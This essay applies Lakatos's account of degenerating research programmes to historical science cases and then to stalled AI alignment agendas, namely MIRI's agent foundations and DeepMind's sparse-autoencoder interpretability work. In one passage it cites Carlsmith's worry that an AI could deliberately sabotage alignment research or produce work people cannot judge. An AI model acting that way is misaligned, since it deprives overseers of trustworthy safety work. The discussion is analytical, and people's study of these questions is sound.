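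The American physiologist Ancel Keys argued that eating saturated fat raises blood cholesterol, which causes heart disease. He presented the idea at a World Health Organization meeting in 1955, according to Scientific American's *Is There More to a Healthy-Heart Diet Than Cholesterol?* In 1958 he began a study of nearly 13,000 middle-aged men in seven countries. Cholesterol levels and death rates from heart attacks were highest where people ate a lot of saturated fat, as in Finland and the United States. The countries also differed in other ways, so the comparison could not show that fat was the cause.

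*A critical analysis of the role of cholesterol in atherogenesis* (Sloop, 1999) had already applied Lakatos's term to the theory that high blood cholesterol speeds up the clogging of arteries. But by then the theory had passed a difficult test of its prediction that a drug that lowers cholesterol should save the lives of people with heart disease. The Scandinavian 4S trial, published in 1994, gave 4,444 heart patients either a placebo or a statin, a drug that reduces the body's production of cholesterol.

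Worrall (2021), in *Statins, Strokes and Me*, objects to how researchers presented such results. They announced that the statin had cut deaths from heart disease by 41 per cent, which is the relative reduction. The absolute reduction was 3.5 percentage points, so doctors had to treat about 29 patients for several years to prevent one such death. In PROSPER, a later trial in older people, the absolute reduction was 0.9 points for deaths from heart disease and 0.3 for deaths from all causes. Worrall also says that the reduction in deaths from all causes in 4S was "a lot lower still" than 3.5 points. This is wrong, because 256 of the 2,223 patients on the placebo died and 182 of the 2,221 on the statin, a difference of 3.3 points.

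Absolute figures matter a great deal to a patient deciding whether to take a statin, but less to the charge of degeneration, because a small effect that supporters predicted in advance is still a confirmed new prediction. Worrall could reply with a point that Lakatos takes from the psychologist Paul Meehl (p. 89, footnote). If a theory predicts only some difference between two groups, it becomes easier to confirm as studies grow larger, because larger studies can detect trivial differences.

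The cholesterol theory does better than this. In 2005 researchers combined 14 statin trials with 90,056 participants and found that the benefit was roughly proportional to the fall in LDL, the form of cholesterol that doctors consider harmful. Statins have effects besides lowering LDL, so HEART UK's *Resolving the Cholesterol Controversy*, a page about a book by the lipid specialist Gilbert Thompson, goes too far in calling this proof "beyond any doubt". But drugs that lower LDL by different means have since reduced heart attacks too. Feingold (2025), in *Guidelines for the Management of High Blood Cholesterol*, bases the mainstream view on population studies as well as randomised trials.

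The charge of degeneration is therefore weak against the claim that lowering LDL prevents heart disease. It is stronger against advice to avoid saturated fat, since dietary trials have given mixed results. A historian who tried to count degenerating programmes would face many such disputes, usually with much less evidence to settle them.

### What citation studies measure

No survey of degenerating programmes seems to exist, but researchers have measured how often scientists take up a paper after overlooking it for years. In "The Myth of Delayed Recognition" (2004), Wolfgang Glänzel and Eugene Garfield examined about 450,000 papers from 1980. They found that some 60, or about 1.3 in 10,000, received hardly any citations in their first few years but later became highly cited.

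The figure depends on the cut-off researchers choose. Qing Ke and colleagues avoided a fixed cut-off in "Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science" (2015), which covers more than 22 million papers. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its most-cited year. For each year in between, they subtracted the actual number of citations from the line's value, divided the result by the actual number (or by 1 if there were none), and added up the results. A paper that nobody cites until it receives 20 citations in its tenth year scores 2 + 4 + 6 + … + 18 = 90. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores zero. Ke and colleagues found a continuous range of scores, with no natural boundary between sleeping papers and ordinary ones.

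These studies measure attention to single papers, so most of what they find is dormant work rather than degenerating programmes. One of the highest scores belongs to a recipe for graphite oxide that William Hummers and Richard Offeman published in 1958. The recipe had always worked, but chemists began citing it heavily when they took up graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, after 2004. A degenerating programme may attract plenty of citations throughout its decline, as cholesterol research would have done if Worrall is right. The rate of 1.3 in 10,000 is also a share of all papers, and nobody ever had reason to revive most of them.

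Lakatos's argument depends on how often degenerating programmes recover. To measure this, historians would have to choose a past date and list the programmes that were degenerating then, using only what people wrote at the time. They would then find out what happened to each. The result would still be quite uncertain. If none of 30 randomly chosen programmes recovered, the true rate could still be almost 10 per cent, because at a rate of 9.5 per cent there is a one-in-twenty chance that none of the 30 would recover.

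### Comparing the recoveries with the failures

The table compares the three episodes that arguably count as recoveries with the three failures. The second column counts only the time when a programme was doing badly, so it leaves out the ether's earlier successes.

| Programme | Poor period | Source of the breakthrough | Cost of persisting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prout's hypothesis | About 75 years, 1843–1919 | Outsiders studying radioactivity and electrical discharges | Low, since the measurements were useful anyway | Recovered on a narrow hard core until 1932 |
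| Kinetic theory of gases | About 25 years, 1880–1905 | Mostly supporters | The time of a few theorists | Recovered |
| Energy conservation in beta decay | About 7 years, 1927–34 | Supporters | Very low | Recovered |
| Bohr–Kramers–Slater theory | 11 years, 1925–36 | None | Very low | Failed |
| Vortex atom | More than 20 years from 1867 | None | Part of the time of about 25 scientists | Failed |
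| Mechanical ether | At least 18 years, 1887–1905 | None | Part of many careers | Failed |

The length of the poor period does not distinguish the programmes that recovered from those that did not. If physicists had abandoned every programme after twenty years of poor results, they would have ended the kinetic theory before it recovered. The rule would not have affected the Bohr–Kramers–Slater theory, which was abandoned sooner. The resources needed to persist do not distinguish the programmes either, since nearly all of them needed little. Most of the work took only pen and paper or measurements that were worth making for other reasons. Persisting with a mistaken programme in medicine can do far more harm, because patients may follow advice based on it.

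A more promising sign is that supporters were still making predictions that somebody might later test. Pauli's idea implied an upper limit to the electrons' energies, and Boltzmann's theory implied that entropy should sometimes fall on a small scale. Supporters of the vortex atom derived little that anyone could measure, and Bohr offered no test of average conservation after 1925. But the sign is not reliable, since ether theorists made a testable prediction in 1887 and it failed. Marignac defended a version of Prout's hypothesis that no measurement could contradict, yet part of the hypothesis later returned, though only because outsiders found isotopes.

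Supporters' statements about a programme's prospects were no guide to whether it would recover. At a meeting of the British Association in 1913, the mathematician Augustus Love argued that physicists could still explain the radiation from hot bodies without quanta. Lakatos quotes a report of Love's argument that they had not exhausted the resources of the ordinary theory, and that other formulas fitted the data about as well as Planck's (pp. 79–80). The physicist Hugh Callendar had proposed one of these formulas, and thought the quantum "unthinkable". Boltzmann's supporters could have made a similar plea for patience in the 1890s on behalf of atomism, which did recover.

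Hindsight also makes it easy to find a sign that seems to predict recovery. Suppose a historian checks a feature unrelated to success, and each of the six programmes has an even chance of having it. The chance that it will perfectly separate the three recoveries from the three failures, in either direction, is 2/2⁶, or one in 32. If the historian tries 20 unrelated features of this kind, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or about 47 per cent. Any proposed sign therefore needs testing on programmes that were not used to find it.

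Harmony is an example. In a passage that Crupi quotes in the collection by Frigg and colleagues, Kuhn wrote that the harmony of Copernicus's system could appeal only to a "limited and perhaps irrational subgroup" of astronomers. That group chose well, but supporters of the vortex atom, a theory that failed, also admired the harmony of their theory.

### Kitcher's division of labour

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990) that scientists in a field can divide their effort sensibly without knowing which programme will succeed. If every scientist joins the leading programme because it looks the most promising, the last few recruits add very little and might have done more good elsewhere.

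Suppose that 20 scientists are trying to solve a problem, with n of them on a leading programme and m on a weak one. The chances of success are

leading programme: 0.6(1 − 0.8ⁿ)

weak programme: 0.1(1 − 0.5ᵐ)

These formulas can be read as giving the leading programme a 60 per cent chance of being right and, if it is, giving each person working on it a 20 per cent chance of finding the solution. The weak programme has only a 10 per cent chance of being right, but if it is, each person working on it has a 50 per cent chance of finding the solution. If at most one of the programmes can be right, the total chance of finding the solution is the sum of the two results.

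| On the leading programme | On the weak programme | Chance that the field succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 59.3% |
| 19 | 1 | 64.1% |
| 18 | 2 | 66.4% |
| 17 | 3 | 67.4% |
| 16 | 4 | 67.7% |
| 15 | 5 | 67.6% |
| 10 | 10 | 63.5% |

The best split is 16 people on the leading programme and 4 on the weak one. The sixteenth person on the leading programme adds 0.42 percentage points, but would add only 0.31 on the weak one. The fourth person on the weak programme adds 0.63 points, but would add only 0.34 on the leading one.

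Kitcher also argued that ambition can help. Suppose that scientists care only about getting the credit, and that everyone in a successful group has an equal chance of it. With all 20 on the leading programme, each has a chance of about 3 per cent, so a scientist who moves to the weak one raises their own chance to 5 per cent. A second would also gain by moving, but a third would not. The resulting split of 18 and 2, which nobody planned, gives the field a 66.4 per cent chance of success, much better than if everyone had joined the leading programme. This requires scientists to know roughly what their colleagues are working on and how good each programme is. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg objected in 2011 that scientists often do not know this.

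The best split depends on the base rate, which nobody has measured. If the weak programme's chance of being right is 1 per cent rather than 10, only two people should work on it. If the chance is one in a thousand, nobody should. The break-even point is about one in 290, where one person on the weak programme adds as much as a twentieth person on the leading one. A small effort is therefore worthwhile over a wide range of rates, but not at the lower of the two rates consistent with four recoveries.

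It depends even more on whether supporters could produce the recovery themselves. Suppose the weak programme still has a 10 per cent chance of being right, but each person has only a 1 per cent chance of showing it. The first recruit would add 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for a twentieth person on the leading programme, so all 20 should work on the leading one. Prout's hypothesis was probably in this position in 1860. Something in it was right, but chemists could not have discovered isotopes by weighing silver chloride, however many of them tried.

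The calculation also assumes that both solutions are equally valuable, that all scientists cost the same, and that work on one programme does not help the other. If the two programmes could succeed independently, and a second success would add nothing, the best split becomes 17 and 3. The model covers only one round of work, but in practice scientists learn from failure. If all 20 fail, the chance that the weak programme is right drops from 10 per cent to about 1.9 per cent, and the leading programme's chance drops from 60 per cent to about 5 per cent. Both are then probably wrong, so the field should put more effort into finding a third approach.

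Lakatos advised foundations to refuse money to degenerating programmes. Unless supporters can work without funding, this means choosing the top row of the table, which lowers the field's chance of success by more than eight percentage points with the original numbers. If a programme can recover only through outsiders, his advice does not reduce the field's chance of success. Funders could better distinguish the two situations by asking what a group would do with the money. In 1933 the supporters of conservation could have answered that they wanted to measure the fastest electrons from thorium C, and that conservation required the two totals to agree.

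## What the cases imply for struggling AI alignment agendas

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai describe alignment research as the attempt to develop techniques that ensure AI systems do not cause harm. An alignment agenda is a continuing plan for such research, based on shared assumptions about what will work. Researchers on at least two well-known agendas have publicly reported stalling or cutting back. Supporters of those agendas could cite the kinetic theory of gases as a reason to continue.

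### Writers who have used these cases

Few writers have applied Lakatos or his cases to alignment. Adam Shimi's *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022) comes closest. Shimi, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, would not have bet on any alignment proposal of the time, but thought the field was making progress because science usually advances through ideas that are partly wrong. The essay's first example is heliocentrism, which at first predicted observations less accurately than Ptolemy's system. For each of seven lines of alignment research, Shimi gives a doubt and something it might still contribute, then concludes that the field needs more variety.

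Copernican astronomy is a weak precedent for the recovery of a struggling alignment agenda. The early Copernicans could explain known facts without adjusting their theory, and their main new predictions had not yet been tested. Their success gives little reason to expect much from an agenda with neither advantage.

One commenter on *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* accepted that many great ideas first looked like garbage, but bet that a lot of actual garbage had too, and asked whether the great ideas had shared any recognisable quality at the time. They also pointed out that historians count an idea as a success if it solves any important problem, while alignment researchers need ideas that solve one particular problem. By the alignment researchers' standard, the vortex atom would still be a failure even though it helped to start knot theory. Another commenter warned that alignment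 might be impossible, like solving every fifth-degree equation using only arithmetic and roots, and wanted a few people to look for a proof that it is.

Prout's hypothesis comes up in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Michael Nielsen*, an April 2026 interview about whether AI could automate science. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, concluded that somebody has to keep working on rival programmes while the evidence is against them. Nielsen, a physicist, agreed. He noted that astronomers found Neptune by positing an unseen planet to explain an anomaly in the orbit of Uranus, but the same idea failed for Mercury, and nobody could have known in advance which explanation would succeed. Nielsen also warned of selection bias, because nearly all apparent exceptions to a good theory turn out to have a dull explanation. Neither speaker applied the argument to alignment.

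*The Copernican Revolution from the Inside* compares Copernican astronomy to deep learning, the method behind current AI. Deep learning researchers kept to their models for decades without encouraging results, until computers became powerful enough. As with Prout's hypothesis, much of the help came from outside the research programme.

### MIRI's mathematical work on agents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, says it turned to agent foundations in 2013. Agent foundations is the search for a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and choose. Its supporters hoped such a theory would let people build an AI whose goals they understood.

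A result about cooperation shows what the work was like. Two programs play one round of a game in which each gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. Each program can read the other's code, and cooperates if it can prove that the other will. They might seem likely to wait for each other for ever. But by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate:

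1. If P is provable, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Each program then cooperates, so P is true.
3. The formal system can prove steps 1 and 2, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P.

Both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published another result, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. These results are theorems, so they have no success or error rates.

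Between 2017 and 2020 MIRI gave priority to different projects that involved more engineering, though some staff continued with agent foundations. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy were now the organization's top priority because it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI. The newsletter also promised to keep supporting technical research, but within months MIRI had closed the agent foundations team. Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote in August of being out of a job for a little over a month. By December MIRI (2024) was saying that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

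People who know the work disagree about its value. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one employee called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. An early contributor wrote in a 2026 comment on the opening post of Richard Ngo's series *What just happened?* that they loved the subject but did not think it had much to do with the AI systems companies are now building.

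### Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere hoped to break these lists into parts with meanings people could understand, such as "this text is in French" or "this person intends harm". If they succeeded, they might notice when a model was planning something dangerous.

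Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. In a common version, it turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of features f, and then rebuilds an approximation x̂ from them:

f = max(0, Wx + b) and x̂ = Vf + c

Training chooses the numbers in W, V, b and c to make the following total as small as possible:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

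The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, and the other term penalises using many features at once. The weight λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept, although training does not specify which concepts to find.

The linear probe is a simpler tool that detects one concept the researcher chooses. It takes a weighted sum of the activations, with weights learned from labelled examples, and classifies the concept as present when the sum is high enough.

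In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders were useful for detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. Linear probes did almost perfectly. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new kinds of request. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of that gap. The team cited this result and parallel work as its reason for giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

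In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on 113 datasets. They made detection harder in four ways: providing few examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, mislabelling some examples, and changing the kind of text between training and testing. They hypothesised that ready-made concepts would help most in these conditions. The autoencoders sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. Two of the five researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind test, so the two results are not fully independent. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall being discouraged when promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong method to compare them with, because they "really wanted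 SAEs to win".

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists three earlier successes for the method, all from 2024. Researchers used autoencoders to remove bias from a classifier, find undesirable features in a model of human preferences, and stop a model from producing a certain kind of code. Each study examined a single example, and the comparisons varied in rigour. For the bias task, simply deleting gendered words also worked well.

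Later evidence has been mixed at best. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, tested the method on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. A close fit was therefore poor evidence that the method had found the right features, just as it was poor evidence for Dumas's quarter-units.

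### The four questions

The table covers the same four questions for each agenda as for the historical cases. Neither agenda has recovered, so the third question becomes who might bring about a recovery.

| Question | Agent foundations | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Did it degenerate? | Unclear, because it made almost no predictions about real AI systems | Partly. An important prediction failed, but the work was young |
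| Was a rival ahead? | Yes on how companies would build AI. There is no clear rival theory of agents | Yes for detecting a chosen concept. Linear probes cannot find concepts that nobody has thought of |
| Who could produce a recovery? | Possibly supporters, if they can apply the theory to neural networks | Supporters or others who study the insides of models |
| Would it be the same programme? | Doubtful, because people disagree about what belongs to it | Yes, if activations still break down into a few meaningful features |

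Theorems about ideal agents, such as those in agent foundations, follow from their definitions, so no experiment on a language model can refute them. Lakatos's test for degeneration applies only if somebody adds a claim about real systems. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) proposes a third category for programmes that are neither progressing nor degenerating. Agent foundations fits this category better than either of Lakatos's.

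MIRI did hold one relevant belief about real systems. In *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, interprets MIRI as having argued that aligning AI built with existing methods was probably infeasible. Ngo says events have vindicated people who expected these methods to bring AI close to human-level general intelligence without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence. But this does not show that AI built with them can be aligned, so MIRI's claim is still open.

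The work on sparse autoencoders is easier to judge. Researchers stated in advance where the method should help, and it did not help there. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, newer designs reconstructed activations better but did no better on the tasks that mattered. They would be ad hoc in Lakatos's second sense if their designers had expected better detection. But the work on language models was only about two years old when DeepMind cut it back, much younger than the kinetic theory was in 1880. That is a short time in which to call a programme degenerate.

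The success of linear probes also supports part of the hard core of the sparse autoencoder agenda. A linear probe works only if a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the activations, and sparse autoencoders are based on the same assumption. That assumption could be true even if sparse autoencoders are a poor way to find the directions, so an agenda can fail as engineering even though its main idea is right.

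People already disagree about whether agent foundations could recover as the same programme. A reader of *What just happened?* listed promising recent work, including multi-agent game theory and a theory of agents based on causal diagrams, and Ngo counted both as agent foundations. If the label covers any successful theory of agents, a recovery is almost guaranteed, as it was for the belief in the unity of matter. Supporters could avoid this problem by writing down now which original assumptions they expect to survive.

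### Deadlines

Nobody was harmed by waiting until 1919 to learn why chlorine's atomic weight is not a whole number, but alignment researchers may have to finish before somebody builds an AI that people cannot control. Shimi wrote in 2022 that many people with short forecasts expected advanced AI in 5 to 15 years, which puts the deadline between 2027 and 2037. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists dates that leaders of large AI companies have given for fully automating AI research, ranging from mid-2027 to 2035.

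If the last of those dates is right, about nine years remain. Of the three historical programmes that arguably recovered, only energy conservation in beta decay recovered that quickly. Three cases are too few to establish a typical recovery time, and the companies' forecasts may be wrong. But Prout's hypothesis would support an argument for patience only if the deadline were much later.

A recovery might also have to happen in several stages. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* reports a conversation in which the alignment researcher John Wentworth guessed that the field was perhaps three paradigms away from the right one. Wentworth did not think natural abstraction, the idea behind his own agenda, was a good paradigm yet, but expected it to lead to a better one. This is a reasonable hope for a young science. But judging a paradigm by whether it leads to a better one has the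 same weakness as Lakatos's creative shifts, because nobody can apply the test until the better paradigm arrives.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 post, guesses that alignment work is 10 to 20 per cent done and not on course to finish in time. It proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining more time. MIRI's policy work also aims to gain time. If governments suspended frontier AI research for decades, waiting would do less harm, and MIRI would have a stronger reason to reopen the mathematical agenda it closed.

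### Changing systems

Stas's atomic weights remained useful for decades because chlorine did not change between his measurements and Aston's. AI systems change within months, and Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* points out that AI will have radically transformed any future world in which the company's safety research matters. A precise measurement of a current model may therefore be of little use later.

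This affects the two agendas differently. Researchers have to train a new sparse autoencoder for each model, and if future models store information in another way, the successes and failures of 2025 may no longer be relevant. A theorem about agents does not depend on how the agents are built, but it applies to a real system only if that system resembles the agent in the theorem. Language models do not decide whether to cooperate by searching for proofs about each other's code.

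### Resuming an old agenda with AI help

AI can now do much of mathematical research. In 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the kinds of problem on which quantum computers can greatly outperform ordinary ones. A largely automated system produced the proof and improved the result twice. The final version passed a check in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. A small group that wanted to resume agent foundations could now have AI write many of its proofs, and would need far less money than MIRI did.

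The main difficulty, though, was finding a definition of an agent that covers real AI systems and still allows useful theorems. Proofs were easier. The argument from Löb's theorem takes three steps once someone has stated the problem. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Nielsen described programmers who once took three weeks to write a prototype and now take three hours, and who are now short of good design ideas instead. Alignment researchers may also find themselves short of good ideas.

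In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith writes that an AI could produce work that looks right but that people cannot judge, or could deliberately sabotage the research. He expects conceptual work to be harder to evaluate than experiments. This favours autoencoders over agent foundations, because researchers can test whether a detector catches harmful requests, while the proof assistant Lean can check that a theorem follows from a definition but not that the definition is the right one.

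AI help also shortens only part of a delay. Suppose half of the kinetic theory's 25 poor years went to thinking and calculation, and half to waiting for instruments and data. Doing the thinking and calculation ten times faster would have reduced the 25 years to just under 14. Prout's supporters would have gained even less, because they lacked the right equipment.

### The case for patience

Ngo's *What just happened?* makes the strongest recent case for staying with agent foundations. Ngo argues that researchers could use a theory of intelligence to align the neural networks that companies will build anyway. In Ngo's account, both sides of an old debate saw such a theory as useful mainly for building a safe AI from scratch. Using it on neural networks would answer the complaint that MIRI's theory has no connection with current AI, but Ngo still has to show how to apply it.

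In the discussion of *What just happened?*, Ngo also argues that MIRI's plan failed gracefully. Its first step was to understand agents, so when progress stopped, the loss was mostly some researchers' time. Ngo contrasts this with practical alignment work that made chatbots more useful and brought billions of dollars into AI development. Critics replied that a real insight into intelligence could also speed up dangerous AI, and Ngo admitted this was a gap in the argument.

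Others in that discussion appealed to history. One participant answered the objection that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics by arguing that motion looked hopelessly complicated before Newton, and life before Darwin, but conceded that some fields have stayed complicated. Arguments like this are weak because they select famous successes. A better argument for patience was that only a few people have ever seriously tried to find such a theory of intelligence. If so, agent foundations resembles the wave theory of light before Fresnel, which was undeveloped rather than degenerating.

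In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), Wentworth explains why hard agendas may look worse than they are. A new researcher, Alice, might work on a hard problem for a few months, realise that she has made no headway, and leave for policy work. Another, Bob, might pick an easier problem, get small results and stay. If this happens often, the field fills up with people like Bob whether or not the easy problems matter, though Wentworth allows that they may. Funders who compare records should therefore ask how hard each problem was. But a poor record can also mean that the approach is wrong, since Alice would have made no headway in that case either.

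### The case for moving people elsewhere

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the DeepMind team changed course. The team wants researchers to choose problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, and to measure their progress on test tasks that give clear feedback. It has also found that the skills people learned while studying the insides of models transfer well to other neglected problems.

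The team's own history supports this approach. Researchers learned from a concrete task within about two years that sparse autoencoders worked less well than they had hoped, while MIRI worked on agent foundations for about a decade without a comparable test. But the approach depends on good test tasks. If the greatest dangers appear only in systems more capable than any that exist, researchers could do well on every available task and still miss them.

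MIRI cut its research because it thought alignment was too hard to solve in time, but some people have left speculative work for the opposite reason. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough and there was "no point" in more speculative alignment research. Each decision could be reasonable given the belief behind it, but the two beliefs contradict each other. The article argues that there has been real progress but that some of the biggest problems are far from solved, so it agrees with neither.

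These reasons do not depend on whether an agenda has degenerated, so a supporter cannot answer them with stories of recovery. Garriga-Alonso's reason would apply to a successful agenda as well as a failing one, and MIRI's would apply to any agenda that needs more time than is left.

### Records, small groups and main bets

Keeping an agenda on record takes little effort, and both of these deserve it. The autoencoder researchers did this well by publishing their failures and their test code, so anyone can rerun the tests on a new model. MIRI published its work on agent foundations, but in 2018 it adopted a policy of keeping most of its newer engineering research private. Outsiders cannot easily revive those private projects, just as Copernicus could not build on whatever Aristarchus had worked out about the planets.

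Keeping a few people on an agenda requires more justification. They should be able to name something they could find out, as supporters of energy conservation could in 1933. For sparse autoencoders, a fair test would be to hide an unexpected fault in a model and see whether the method helps people find it faster than other methods. Linear probes would be at a disadvantage, because nobody would know what to train them to detect. For agent foundations, somebody would have to derive a claim about trained neural networks that other researchers do not already expect. A small group could reasonably spend a year or two looking for one, especially with AI to do the proofs. If it found none, the theory might still be good mathematics, but the case for funding it with money meant for safety would be weak.

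Neither agenda's record justifies making it a main bet. Even a better agenda should not get all of the field's effort. In alignment, unlike in Kitcher's model, a second success can add something. Dung and Mai note that no single technique guarantees safety, so the field increasingly combines several. Suppose two safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten. If their failures are independent, together they miss one in a hundred, but if they fail on the same actions, the second adds nothing. A modest agenda can therefore be worth funding even if it never overtakes the leading one, provided it would work where the leading one fails.
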